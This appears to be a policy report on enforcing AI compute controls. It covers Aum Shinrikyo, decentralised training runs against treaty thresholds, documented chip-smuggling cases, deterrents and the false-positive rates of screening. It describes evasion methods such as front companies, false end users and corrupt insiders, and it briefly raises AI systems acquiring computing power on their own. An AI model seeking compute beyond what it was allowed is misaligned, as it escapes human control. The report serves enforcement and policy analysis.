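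Aum was rich. More than a thousand members lived in its communes and had handed over everything they owned. Others paid for courses and initiations, and the sect also ran a chain of discount computer shops staffed by members who worked for almost nothing. In 1995, US Senate investigators reported estimates that its assets were worth about $1 billion. That figure is hard to check and may be much too high, but Aum could certainly pay for a large weapons programme. A common estimate for the cost of the chemical part alone is $30 million.

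$30 million would buy about 860 H100s at $35,000 each. Under the assumptions used earlier, they would reach the draft treaty's ban at 10²⁴ FLOP in five weeks and the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in a little under a year. Few sects have that much money, but an enforcer can't assume that none does.

Aum also recruited scientists. Hideo Murai, who ran its technical projects, had studied astrophysics at Osaka University. Masami Tsuchiya, its chief chemist, had a master's degree in organic chemistry. Seiichi Endo had been a graduate student in virology at Kyoto University, and Tomomasa Nakagawa was a doctor. All four had ordinary scientific training but were not weapons experts. Their leader gave them laboratories, money and a purpose.

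### Purchases that looked like ordinary business

Aum bought its chemicals through front companies such as Hasegawa Chemical. Sarin's ingredients also have industrial uses, so to a supplier the orders looked like ordinary trade between chemical firms. The sect's clinic gave it a reason to buy medical and laboratory supplies. When it wanted machine tools to make rifles, it took over Okamura Ironworks, a struggling engineering firm with a real history of buying and using such equipment.

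Some of Aum's companies did real work, unlike the shell companies in the chip cases. Janford Realtor allegedly never completed a property deal, which a supplier could have discovered, but a supplier who checked Aum's computer shops would have found computers and customers. In 2000, five years after the attack, Tokyo police discovered that software firms linked to the sect had written programs for government agencies and dozens of companies, including a system to track police cars. Many of the customers had never dealt with Aum's firms directly because they had hired another contractor, which subcontracted the work.

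An AI developer with the same beliefs would find it easier to buy what it needed. A sect in the United States could buy 860 H100s without a licence and without lying, as long as it kept the chips in the country. Only a regime that limits who may hold chips, such as the proposed treaty, would give the seller a reason to question the buyer.

### Warnings that nobody put together

In November 1989 Aum members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. One of the killers dropped an Aum badge in the family's home, but police treated the case as a disappearance for years.

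In September 1993 Asahara and a group of followers flew to Australia, where the sect had bought a remote sheep station. Customs officers in Perth found acid in containers labelled as hand soap. A court fined two of the travellers, Endo and Nakagawa, for carrying dangerous goods on an aircraft. The group went on to the station and tested sarin on sheep.

In June 1994, Aum members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of judges hearing a land case against the sect. Eight people died. Police suspected a local man who kept chemicals at home and whose wife was among the injured. A few weeks later, people living near Aum's compound at Kamikuishiki, below Mount Fuji, complained of a foul smell. Police took soil samples there, and by November they had found a chemical that sarin leaves behind when it breaks down.

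The *Yomiuri Shimbun*, a national newspaper, published that finding on 1 January 1995. Aum then destroyed most of its sarin and hid its production equipment behind a shrine. Police prepared to search the compound, and Asahara, who expected the search, ordered the subway attack to disrupt it.

The two places were in different prefectures, each with its own police force. Officers were also wary of appearing to persecute a registered religion, and making sarin was not a crime in Japan until parliament banned it in April 1995. A cloud provider that sees only one small training job has a similar problem to the police force that had only a bad smell to investigate.

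### Where Aum's technical work failed

Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons failed. In the summer of 1993 members sprayed anthrax from the roof of an eight-storey building in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody fell ill. In 2001 a team led by the American geneticist Paul Keim reported that the bacteria matched a practically harmless strain used in animal vaccines. Attempts with botulinum toxin also failed.

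The chemists did better, but only on a small scale. Tsuchiya's laboratory made about 30 kilograms of sarin in early 1994. The factory at Kamikuishiki was supposed to make 70 tonnes, but leaks and accidents stopped it from ever working properly. The sarin used in the subway was impure and made in a hurry, from an ingredient left over after the clear-out in January.

Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (Center for a New American Security, 2011) and concluded that the sect's strict hierarchy helped it start and finance such projects but distorted the work. Asahara gave technical jobs to people he trusted, whether or not they were the best qualified, and secrecy kept out anyone who could have corrected their mistakes.

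These failures are only partly reassuring about AI. Aum had to make weapons that nobody sells, whereas AI chips arrive finished and tested, and much of the knowledge needed to train a model is public. A group with chips could still waste them through bad engineering, but it could learn by starting from published code and comparing its results with published ones, which Aum's weapons makers had few chances to do.

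### Training a model over the internet

Many people believe that AI should be open to everyone, or that nobody should slow it down. David Siegel, who chairs the nonprofit Open Athena, says "The frontier of AI shouldn't be built inside a black box". People with these views write, lobby, publish code and train models, all of which is legal. Nothing connects these views with Aum's violence, and someone who holds them would become an adversary of a compute-control regime only by breaking its rules.

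Some of these people want to train models without a data centre, by combining computers in many places. The obstacle is communication, because in ordinary training the chips exchange their results after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model as large as DeepSeek-V3 this way over home connections would take 5,000 years.

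The main remedy is to communicate less often and send less each time. The largest open project to do this trained Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that each participant trained its own copy of the model alone for 30 steps, compared it with the shared version, and sent only the largest changes, 64 out of every 4,096, in a heavily rounded form. This cut the data sent by a factor of more than 146. Changes too small to send counted towards the next round. A program called a validator tested whether a participant's changes improved the model on a sample of text, and chose which to include in the average.

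Anyone could join without approval. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) describes an earlier, smaller project that had also allowed this, training a model with 1.2 billion parameters whose contributors did not have to identify themselves. Such a network provides little information for a know-your-customer check to verify.

Calling Covenant's contributors "volunteers" is misleading. The project rewarded them through a blockchain and expected each to bring at least eight B200s. A server with eight costs around $326,000 in the United States, going by the Financial Times's figures, so contributing one is a business investment. A network that Pluralis, a decentralised-training company, ran in June 2026 comes closer to the popular picture of people lending spare computers. According to Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion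 article by a supporter of the idea, the network trained a model with 8 billion parameters on thousands of processors, some of them in gaming computers.

Covenant-72B trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. With the formula used earlier for BLOOM, that comes to

6 × 72 × 10⁹ × 1.1 × 10¹² ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

The model scored 67.1 percent on a widely used test of general knowledge, slightly above the 65.6 percent of Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. So the method works, but it produced a model about as good as one that was almost three years old.

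0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, disputes that Covenant-72B was the largest. It says in a press release that it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025, using technology it developed with China Mobile. The release does not give the total training compute, which is what a threshold would measure, so it does not show which run was bigger by that measure.

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used for the largest models. It also estimated that the compute used in decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the leading developers. At those rates, decentralised runs would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that the networks can find enough chips to do so this decade. Covenant-72B, finished in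 2026, still falls within Epoch AI's 2025 range, so the gap has probably not narrowed since.

Companies with no interest in openness are also developing these techniques. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) lists GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 among models whose developers spread training over several data centres, and predicts that electricity shortages will make this more common. Banning these techniques would therefore affect the largest companies as well as volunteers.

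### Where the draft treaty would draw the line

All of these projects are legal today. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would not ban a training run the size of Covenant-72B's, which used a little under half of the 10²⁴ FLOP at which the ban starts. Such a run would need approval, though, because it is far above the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP.

Approval would be almost impossible to get, because inspectors would have to be at the training facility, and a network spread over dozens of sites has no single facility. Scher and colleagues also designed their limit of 16 unmonitored H100s to cover networks, by counting chips as one cluster if they are "networked to perform workloads together", however far apart they are. A single server with eight B200s is equivalent to about 18 H100s, so most of Covenant's contributors would have exceeded the limit before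 joining the network.

A network of gaming computers could exceed the limit even if each computer stayed below it. A powerful gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 has about a sixth of an H100's speed at this kind of arithmetic. About 6,000 of them, running eight hours a day for 90 days, would pass 10²⁴ FLOP if they maintained the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier. That efficiency is optimistic for computers linked by home connections.

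The draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for existing models, above which further training would be illegal. After its main training, Covenant-72B was trained briefly on another 14.8 billion tokens to make it useful as a chatbot. This took about 6.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is far below that limit and also below the lower monitoring threshold.

The researchers at Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford University, would violate the proposed treaty by continuing their current work. In September 2026 they started training a model on chips paid for by the foundation of Nvidia's Jensen Huang and his wife. Anyone can follow the run live, and Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) says that the project publishes its code, data recipe and finished models. The model uses 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token, and the plan was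 to train it on 18 trillion tokens by 1 December. That would take about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, two and a half times the proposed limit.

Their research could be illegal too. Scher and colleagues want to restrict work on better training algorithms and on anything that would undermine verification, which could easily include methods for training over slow connections. They concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and hope to keep the ban narrow. But people who regard open science as a principle would have to stop publishing as well as training, and some might refuse.

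### What conviction changes for an enforcer

This kind of refusal has happened before, with software. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away PGP, a program that encrypts email, because he feared that the government would restrict private encryption. American law then treated strong encryption as a weapon that needed an export licence, and PGP soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. During the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, which anyone could take overseas and scan.

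Zimmermann wanted everyone to have the program, so there was no illegal profit to confiscate and no buyer to arrest. By the time the investigation began, nobody could recall the copies. A group that trained a forbidden model out of similar conviction might also publish it. Inspectors would then learn of the violation, but too late to prevent the damage. Ansari points out that nobody can recall or repair a model once its weights are public.

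Fines do little to deter people who act from conviction, who may have little money to lose and may see a trial as a chance to publicize their cause. Aum's members had given up homes, savings and careers before they broke any law. Prison still stops a person from working on the project, but the threat of it deters them less.

Rewards for informers may also work less well on believers, though families and former members can be good sources. Relatives of Aum members complained to lawyers and police years before the attack. Enforcers who want to hear from such people have to treat them as witnesses, not suspects. This is one more reason to distinguish lawful activists from violent sects, because campaigners for open AI who expect to be investigated for their opinions will not report the rare member who plans something illegal.

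Some contributors to networks like Covenant's join for income. If a government banned the rewards, they would probably leave and take most of the expensive hardware with them. The remaining contributors would be more committed but have far fewer chips.

Ansari's warning that a decentralised network has no single off-switch is true of an ideal network but less true of existing ones. Covenant-72B relied on a validator to select contributions and on one company, Cloudflare, to store and distribute them. An order to Cloudflare would have interrupted the run, at least until the participants found another host. Inspectors could also join any network that is open to everyone. A secret network would have to choose its members carefully, which would keep it small.

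### Whether such groups can reach a dangerous scale

There is a good case for enforcers spending little time on ideological groups, because a company or state that breaks the rules could do far more, and far sooner. The groups' largest known training runs are a thousand times smaller than frontier runs, and the biggest depended on paid contributors with expensive servers. Epoch AI also estimates that splitting a run among 10,000 participants would take about six times as much computing as training an equally good model in a data centre.

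But a popular cause can attract a lot of computing power. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak. Epoch AI calculates that 100 days at that rate would total about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the EU's threshold. Those volunteers were supporting medical research with their governments' approval. An illegal project would attract fewer volunteers and could not advertise.

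The more serious reply is that the computing needed keeps falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the FLOP required for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a 1,000-fold gap closes in a little over six years, and a training run the size of Covenant-72B could then produce a model as capable as the best of 2025. The treaty's limit of 16 unmonitored H100s would have to fall below one H100 within three years to give the same protection.

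The estimate is an average from past language models, and the trend may not continue. Companies also find many of the improvements by running large experiments, which the treaty would stop. The treaty would also restrict research, partly because a limit on chips alone would lose its effect as algorithms improved. By then the leading developers might be far ahead, but a weaker model would be just as dangerous unless people had used a better one to build defences.

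### Small models and the cost of stricter limits

Some harm does not require a large training run. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) examined test results for more than 5,000 models that anyone can download. The model size needed to reach a given score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri notes that high scores can mislead because developers sometimes tune a model to the tests.

Puri then took past cases of disinformation, email fraud, voice cloning and faked images, and estimated how much computing an AI model would need to repeat each one. Consumer hardware could handle nearly all of them. Ten V100s, an Nvidia chip from 2017 that export controls do not cover, would have been enough for every case, and a buyer could get all ten second-hand for a few thousand dollars. The estimate assumes that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough, which Puri admits is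 not fully proven.

A group that did these things would break laws against fraud or extortion but no rule about chips. The study therefore shows that some ideological groups would not need to evade compute controls, not that such groups will evade them.

Lowering the thresholds far enough to stop the harmful campaigns would first stop biomedical research and a large part of ordinary business. Puri measured the computing needed for five ordinary uses of AI: recognising objects for self-driving cars, predicting protein structures, transcribing customer service calls, training spam filters and training recommendation systems. Each needed more than any of the campaigns. The computing used for a single biomedical experiment could produce hundreds of millions of fake messages or images.

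Puri suggests testing what models can do instead of relying on how much computing went into them, and protecting the physical materials an attacker would need. An AI model might describe a dangerous virus, but someone would still have to make it in a laboratory. Aum's record supports this only in part. Its biologists had money and equipment but still sprayed Tokyo with a harmless strain, while its chemists got what they needed from suppliers who saw nothing unusual in the orders.

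## How the five adversaries differ and where they work together

The five kinds of adversary differ less in money than in time and in what they need other people to believe. Aum Shinrikyo could have afforded hundreds of AI chips, and brokers with almost no funds of their own have bought thousands with a customer's money. States have two rows in the table because only a state that has signed an agreement has to hide its violation at home.

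| Adversary | Aim | Money | Starting access | Time horizon | Cost of discovery | Usual cover | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State outside the controls | Computing power, and later its own chip industry | Billions | Home factories, national companies, stockpiles | Years to decades | Lost supply routes, little at home | A foreign order from a real business | Needs foreign factories and machines |
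| State inside an agreement | A forbidden model while rivals hold back | Billions | Its own territory, data centres and guards | Months to years | Rivals end their restraint | Civilian work at a declared site | Registered chips, staff who know |
| Company | Chips that earn money | Millions to billions | Accounts with suppliers and cloud providers | A few years | Blacklisting, fines | A subsidiary, a favourable reading of the rules | Depends on suppliers, keeps books |
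| Ideological group | What its beliefs demand | Rarely above tens of millions | The open market, members' skills | Open-ended | Prison, which some accept | A real business or a public project | Few chips, former members who talk |
| Criminal | A resale profit | The customer's | A trading firm, freight contacts | Weeks to months per deal | Prison, seized goods | A false end user | Partners who cooperate with police |
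| Insider | Sales, bribes or loyalty | Little | The power to approve or vouch | A sales quarter, sometimes a career | Job, career, prison | Ordinary sales work | Private messages, honest colleagues |

An adversary's time horizon determines which penalties arrive soon enough to matter. The Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed 17 months after the end-use check. In that time, a broker could have finished several deals and closed his company. Alibaba will still want chips in 2030, so even a slow penalty can hurt it.

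The scheme leaves out AI systems that might acquire computing power on their own account, with no person or organisation directing them.

### What each haul could have trained

Researchers compare chips of different generations by converting them to H100 equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* divides each chip's peak speed by the H100's. An H200 counts as one H100 because it has the same speed, though it has more memory. At the numerical precision commonly used for training, a B200 or B300 counts as about 2.3 H100s and an A100 as about 0.32. The figures below assume that all the chips in a haul ran together for 90 days at 40 percent of their peak speed.

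| Haul | Status of the facts | Chips | Equivalent in H100s | FLOP in 90 days | Highest threshold passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor | Alleged | 400 A100s | 126 | 3.9 × 10²³ | None |
| Taiwan, 74 servers | Alleged | 592 B300s | 1,360 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ (draft treaty) |
| Gatekeeper, chips thought to have reached China | Admitted by Hsu | 1,776 | 1,776 | 5.5 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ (draft treaty) |
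| Gatekeeper, everything Hsu agreed to buy | Admitted by Hsu | About 7,000 | 7,000 | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ (EU) |
| Lui, $300 million | Alleged | Up to 8,500 | Up to 8,500 | Up to 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ (EU) |
| Super Micro, $510 million | Alleged; Sun pleaded guilty | 12,500–14,600 | 15,000–29,000 | 4.5–8.9 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ (EU) |
| Super Micro, $2.5 billion | Alleged; Sun pleaded guilty | 61,000–71,000 | 71,000–141,000 | 2.2–4.3 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ (revoked US order) |

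The Taiwanese figure assumes eight chips per server, and Lui's assumes that he sold only H100s, although he allegedly sold A100s too. The figure of 1,776 comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates all chip smuggling to China and bases this figure on Hsu's plea agreement.

The Super Micro ranges are wide because the mix of chips is not public. The low end is based on H100s at $35,000 each, and the high end on B200s at $326,000 per server of eight. Epoch AI assumes an even mix and estimates about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s. It also quotes the indictment as alleging that most of the servers Company-1 ordered for the defendants went to China. If that is true, the amount diverted was more than half of the figure in the last row, which would still be enough for 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days.

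Megaspeed is not in the table because nobody has shown that its chips went to China. It imported at least 136,000 chips, and Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to reporting that Epoch AI quotes. The other 50,000 may be in China, in storage or in transit. In Epoch AI's model, anywhere from none to all of them could have been diverted.

Most of these hauls probably ended up in more than one place. The Gatekeeper chips had at least two buyers, agents seized some, and the rest left the United States over several months. The Taiwanese servers allegedly went by three routes to more than one buyer. Resellers in China then divide the supply further. One told the New York Times in 2024 that companies ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time. Three hundred H100s would perform about 9 × 10²³ FLOP in 90 days, just below the threshold for the draft treaty's ban.

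State-linked universities seem to buy even fewer. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that traces illicit trade, searched Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, for $1.7 million in all.

There are exceptions. A broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 chips for a Chinese appliance maker. Those chips could reach the EU's threshold in about four months. If the Super Micro servers all went to Alibaba, which denies receiving any, the company could have put them in one cluster. But a cloud company might prefer to use them to run finished models for its customers.

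Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips equal to 660,000 H100s had reached China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate is about a third of the country's computing power. The dies Huawei obtained from TSMC could do the inference work of 450,000 to 650,000 H100s, though they are less suited to training. A single state-backed buyer with one good source may therefore have obtained nearly as much computing power as all the smugglers combined.

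### Several roles in one diversion

Because the five types are roles more than groups, one diversion can need three of them. A buyer with state or corporate money wants the chips. A broker uses that money to place an order the seller can accept. If the seller checks its customers closely, an insider may have to vouch for the customer.

Every diversion known to Epoch AI went through middlemen. It estimates that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through China's grey market, while users arrange their own imports of the rest. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so resellers can advertise for customers.

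This division of labour also protects the buyer. C4ADS found that the universities bought their chips as part of much larger contracts and through companies without credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. A university that buys this way never has to meet the smuggler, who may not know that his customer is reselling to a public institution.

The Financial Times has described a still wider mix of participants around Megaspeed. Its account includes Chinese gaming companies, intermediaries in Southeast Asia, shell companies and people linked to a Cambodian criminal syndicate, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump's Intelligence Chief Acknowledges Restricted US AI Chips Reached China*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. If the account is right, an agency that treated Megaspeed only as a company with a compliance problem would miss the criminals,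 and police could miss the paying customers if they looked only for criminals.

### Who was hardest to replace

An arrest does lasting damage to a network only if the remaining members cannot easily replace the person arrested. In Operation Gatekeeper they could replace almost everybody except the buyers. After agents seized the shipment in Atlanta, Hsu switched to the warehouses around New York. The Wire China found two cases in which pallets sent there came from another vendor, in Massachusetts. The workers who covered labels were even easier to replace. But the money came from China, beyond the reach of a Houston court. The sellers are therefore the best target for enforcement, because few companies can deliver hundreds of baseboards.

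In Taiwan, when one buyer could not pay, Lu of Albatron allegedly found another. Chang of Nvidia was much harder to replace than a buyer, because someone in his position had to report that the site was ready before the sale could go ahead. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* (2026) notes that Nvidia and Super Micro often leave such checks to local salespeople, who have an incentive to sell.

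Liaw's alleged role at Super Micro was similar. Sun was only one of several brokers, and another broker helped him stage the dummy servers. But compliance staff kept stopping Company-1's orders, and few people had the rank to argue with them on behalf of a $2.5 billion customer.

No insider at a manufacturer appears in the charges against Lui and the Janford defendants. Janford had no credible business, so it depended on willing vendors such as Raymond. Lui had a real company that could approach manufacturers directly. A business like that takes years to build, but many already exist, and any of their owners could take his place.

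Huawei could not have found a substitute for TSMC. It could have looked for another chip designer to place its order, although designers with TSMC accounts are much rarer than shell companies.

Enforcers therefore gain most by focusing on the people who must approve large orders at foundries, server builders and chip makers' local offices, because such approvals are scarce and there are many brokers. Arresting brokers is still worthwhile because they can identify everyone else involved. Epoch AI adds that catching a repeat offender also reveals his earlier deals, even if the chips can't be recovered.

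### Does technical skill matter?

Ansari's ranking of adversaries by technical skill is a poor guide to these cases, which depended mainly on paperwork, access and trust, such as a false end user, a misleading site report or a manager whom colleagues believed. The most advanced tool in the Super Micro indictment is a hair dryer. Even Huawei, which belongs with the states in Ansari's top tier, got its dies through an ordinary customer's order. International Business Times UK's *Smugglers Reportedly Pair $4,000 AI Memory With Cheap Server Chips* reports an exception, a trade in restricted memory chips that requires delicate workshop skills. It also describes a broker who regards his work as a contribution to China.

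The cases that reach court over-represent careless smugglers. Gong allegedly gave instructions in a group chat of 20 to 30 people, and Sun prepared the dummy servers in front of surveillance cameras. More careful smugglers might use methods that no indictment has described.

Nobody knows how many such smugglers there are. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have detected about 25 percent of diverted computing power, but considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. The estimate is an informed guess, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

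Other evidence suggests much of the trade never reaches court. Gregory Allen, who studies export controls at CSIS, told a House committee about eight smuggling networks whose members had spoken to The Information by mid-2024. Each showed evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. GZERO Media counted only about six smuggling cases that the Justice Department had brought by December 2026, and some of those concern later deals.

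For their Center for a New American Security report, Grunewald and Fist also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, but Grunewald and Fist call this data patchy and probably unreliable.

Trade statistics show another gap. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion difference could include servers from the Super Micro case, so it can't simply be added to the total from known cases.

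The visible part of this hidden trade looks much like the trade in the court records, with middlemen, resellers and goods passing through third countries. This gives some reason to think that paperwork and trust matter there too. But marketplace listings cover only sellers who advertise, and customs data covers only declared goods. A state agency that arranges its own imports would appear in neither, so the known cases are better evidence about brokers than about states.

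Another, simpler reason smugglers have not attacked the chips is that they did not need to, since an H100 works as well in Shenzhen as in Texas. That could change if Congress passes the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced AI chips to verify their location. Nvidia has already built such a feature and offers it as an option, but it opposes making it compulsory, Reuters reports.

Stronger chip security would give smugglers a reason to hire technicians. In mid-2025, a server with eight B200s sold for up to $163,000 more in China than in the United States, or about $20,000 per chip. A broker could afford any attack that cost less than that per chip, and the repair shops in Shenzhen probably have people who could learn to carry one out. Ansari points out that the H100's existing protections were meant for cloud customers who share a machine, and do not stop someone who has physical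 possession of the chip. A software flaw would be especially valuable because the same attack might work on every chip of that model.

Ansari's tiers would then fit the cases much better. Chip security could still be worth having, since every technician is one more person who must be paid and who might talk to the police. It would not replace checks on customers, because a salesman who vouches for a false buyer could also help get the buyer's chips approved for the wrong place.

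### Which deterrent works on whom

Fines work best on companies with assets that a court can reach, but even a broker whose company can pay may still profit after the fines. Suppose investigators detect one deal in four, as Epoch AI assumes, and every detected deal leads to a fine of twice its profit. A broker who earns $1 million on each of four deals would then pay $2 million in fines and keep $2 million. To remove the profit, courts would have to double the fine or investigators would have to catch half of all deals.

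Seizing the chips does more damage than that. In Operation Gatekeeper, the government seized more than $50 million worth of Nvidia products and cash, according to the Justice Department. But the loss may fall on the customer who paid in advance, and a state or a large company can absorb it.

Loss of supply is the strongest threat against a company that expects to keep buying. It fails against a broker who can register a new company, a group that needs chips only once, and a Chinese developer that has no lawful way to buy Blackwells. It can also fail if only one supplier acts. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but the trade records cited by the Financial Times cover deliveries to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary from Aivres, an American server supplier, until December. International Business Times UK does not give monthly figures, so it is unclear how many deliveries came after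 June.

Stopping shipments to whole countries closes such gaps, but it also cuts off legitimate data centres there. GZERO Media reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia.

The threat of prison works best on insiders, because they have careers and families within reach of the police. It also persuades arrested brokers to cooperate. But two of the alleged organisers, Super Micro's Chang and one of the Chens in Taiwan, are fugitives, and prosecutors asked a court to hold Lui without bail because he might flee. Buyers who stay in China face very little risk of prison.

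The odds of arrest usually deter offenders more than the length of the sentence. The Wire China reports that BIS has lost staff steadily since the start of 2025, which probably makes arrest less likely. Offenders may also find a sentence like the year and a day that a court in California imposed in June 2026 tolerable given the profit from a large deal.

Exposure hurts companies that depend on investors. Fortune (2026) reported that Super Micro's shares fell about 12 percent in after-hours trading on the day of the arrests. A fall of that size takes about $56 million off Liaw's $464 million holding. Yet the company says the case has not affected its operations (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*).

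Exposure may harm a state that has signed a treaty more than any other consequence of evasion, but it does little harm to a state that never accepted the rules. Chinese universities and institutes, for example, buy restricted Nvidia chips through public tenders whose records anyone can read. Members of an ideological group may even welcome the attention.

Denial means making chips unobtainable or useless to the wrong people. It is the only measure that does not depend on what an adversary fears, so it is the main defence against people driven by ideology, coerced insiders and states. When Taiwanese customs officers stopped 56 servers, they kept chips equivalent to about 1,030 H100s out of China, whatever the motives of the people behind the order.

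Denial does nothing about chips that have already arrived, and complete denial would be very expensive. Heim told The Wire China that the ideal amount of smuggling is zero, but that reaching zero would not be worth the cost to the government. Against a state, strict denial can also backfire. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which overly strict controls speed up the rival's own chip industry, while overly loose ones allow evasion to continue. Huawei's plan for a largely self-sufficient Chinese chip industry by 2028 suggests that the first risk is real.

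## Telling a violation from legitimate activity

Most known violations of AI chip controls looked like ordinary business on paper, because the violators filled in the same forms as everyone else. A third party, such as a bank, an electricity company or a foreign government, usually held the facts that could have exposed them.

### Six pairs that look alike

Each adversary has an honest counterpart whose activity looks much the same from outside.

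| Honest activity | Violation | What separates them | Who has the evidence | Can the enforcer get it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller | Smuggler | Whether the named customer is running the servers; where the money came from | The customer, banks | Usually in the United States, rarely in China |
| Busy salesman | Corrupt salesman | What he knew; payments on the side | His employer, his phone, his bank | Company files fairly easily, the rest with a court order |
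| Overseas cloud company | Diverter | Serial numbers, electricity use, who pays for computing time | The company, its electricity supplier | As a condition of a licence, or with the host country's help |
| Small chip designer | Front company | Who will buy the finished chips | The designer, the packaging company | Partly, through the foundry |
| Civilian data centre | Covert facility | What the chips compute | The operator and its government | Only through agreed inspections or spying |
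| Hobbyist network | Forbidden training run | Total training compute | The coordinator, sometimes the public | Easily if the network is open |

An honest reseller may be unable to name an end user when it places an order, because resellers often buy stock before they have a customer for it. Within a few months, though, it should be able to put the seller in touch with a customer who has the servers running and can read out their serial numbers. The seller should look up that customer's phone number independently, since a smuggler can supply a false number along with a false name. Bank records are better evidence, but some are out of reach. American investigators can subpoena a bank in Texas and see Chinese money arriving just before a broker pays his supplier, but they generally cannot make a bank in Hong Kong tell them who provided it.

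Company files are more useful for clearing an innocent salesman than for convicting a corrupt one. If a salesman argued impatiently for his customers and all of them have working data centres, he was probably innocent. If one of them has no data centre, he may have been bribed or merely fooled, and investigators may need his private messages to find out which. If he works in Taipei, American investigators also need help from the Taiwanese police.

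A cloud company's refusal to allow an inspection is itself a warning sign. Huang told senators that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its no-sale list after Megaspeed blocked some inspections of shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). An honest company might also turn inspectors away because its customers pay for confidentiality, but it could usually let in an auditor whom both sides accept.

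Finding out who uses the chips is harder. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers may now need to know who their customers' customers are, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to that information. The users can also change after delivery, so a cloud company that passed every check at first may need a licence months later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the remote-access rule covers later changes of use, even by somebody who had no part in the original sale.

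A small chip designer can prove that it is real by having its engineers explain the design, which a shell company could not do. But Sophgo was a real designer, so this test would not have exposed the order for the dies that reached Huawei. Asking who would buy two million finished chips might have exposed it. The packaging company can help answer that question because it knows where it sends the chips.

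BIS now relies partly on a simpler test, which is where the designer has its headquarters. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that designers in some countries, notably Israel, cannot become "authorized" under the new rule. They face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually. A foundry can check a designer's headquarters in minutes, but the address does not show whether an Israeli start-up is working for Huawei.

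The operator of a civilian data centre can show evidence of its work, such as weather forecasts or customer invoices. A state that hides a data centre controls the operator, the electricity company and the road to the site, so outsiders depend on treaty inspections or their own spies.

Under the draft treaty, only the total compute used would make a hobbyist network's training run illegal, and nothing visible changes on the participants' computers when that total passes 10²⁴ FLOP. An inspector can easily find out the total if the network is open. If the network is secret, the coordinator has the records, and an internet provider sees only encrypted traffic.

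### An illustrative example with 1,000 orders

Suppose, as an invented example, that suppliers receive 1,000 large orders and smugglers are behind 20 of them. The base rate, which is the share of all cases that are real violations, is then 2 percent.

A paperwork check catches 90 percent of the smugglers' orders, or 18. It also wrongly flags 10 percent of the 980 honest orders, or 98. These 98 are false positives, meaning legitimate activity mistaken for a violation. Inspectors then visit the sites named in all 116 flagged orders. Among these, they catch 80 percent of the smugglers and wrongly fail 5 percent of the honest customers.

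| Stage | Smugglers' orders caught | Honest orders flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper check | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| Site inspection | 14.4 | 4.9 | 75% |

A paper check that sounds accurate is therefore wrong about five in six of the orders it flags, because honest orders outnumber smugglers' orders 49 to 1. If smugglers were behind only two orders in 1,000, even the site inspection would be wrong about most of the orders it flagged. For every 1,000 orders, it would flag about 1.4 from smugglers and five from honest customers.

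The initial check is still worth doing. If inspectors skipped it and visited all 1,000 sites, they would catch 16 smugglers' orders instead of 14, but they would make nearly nine times as many visits and wrongly fail 49 customers.

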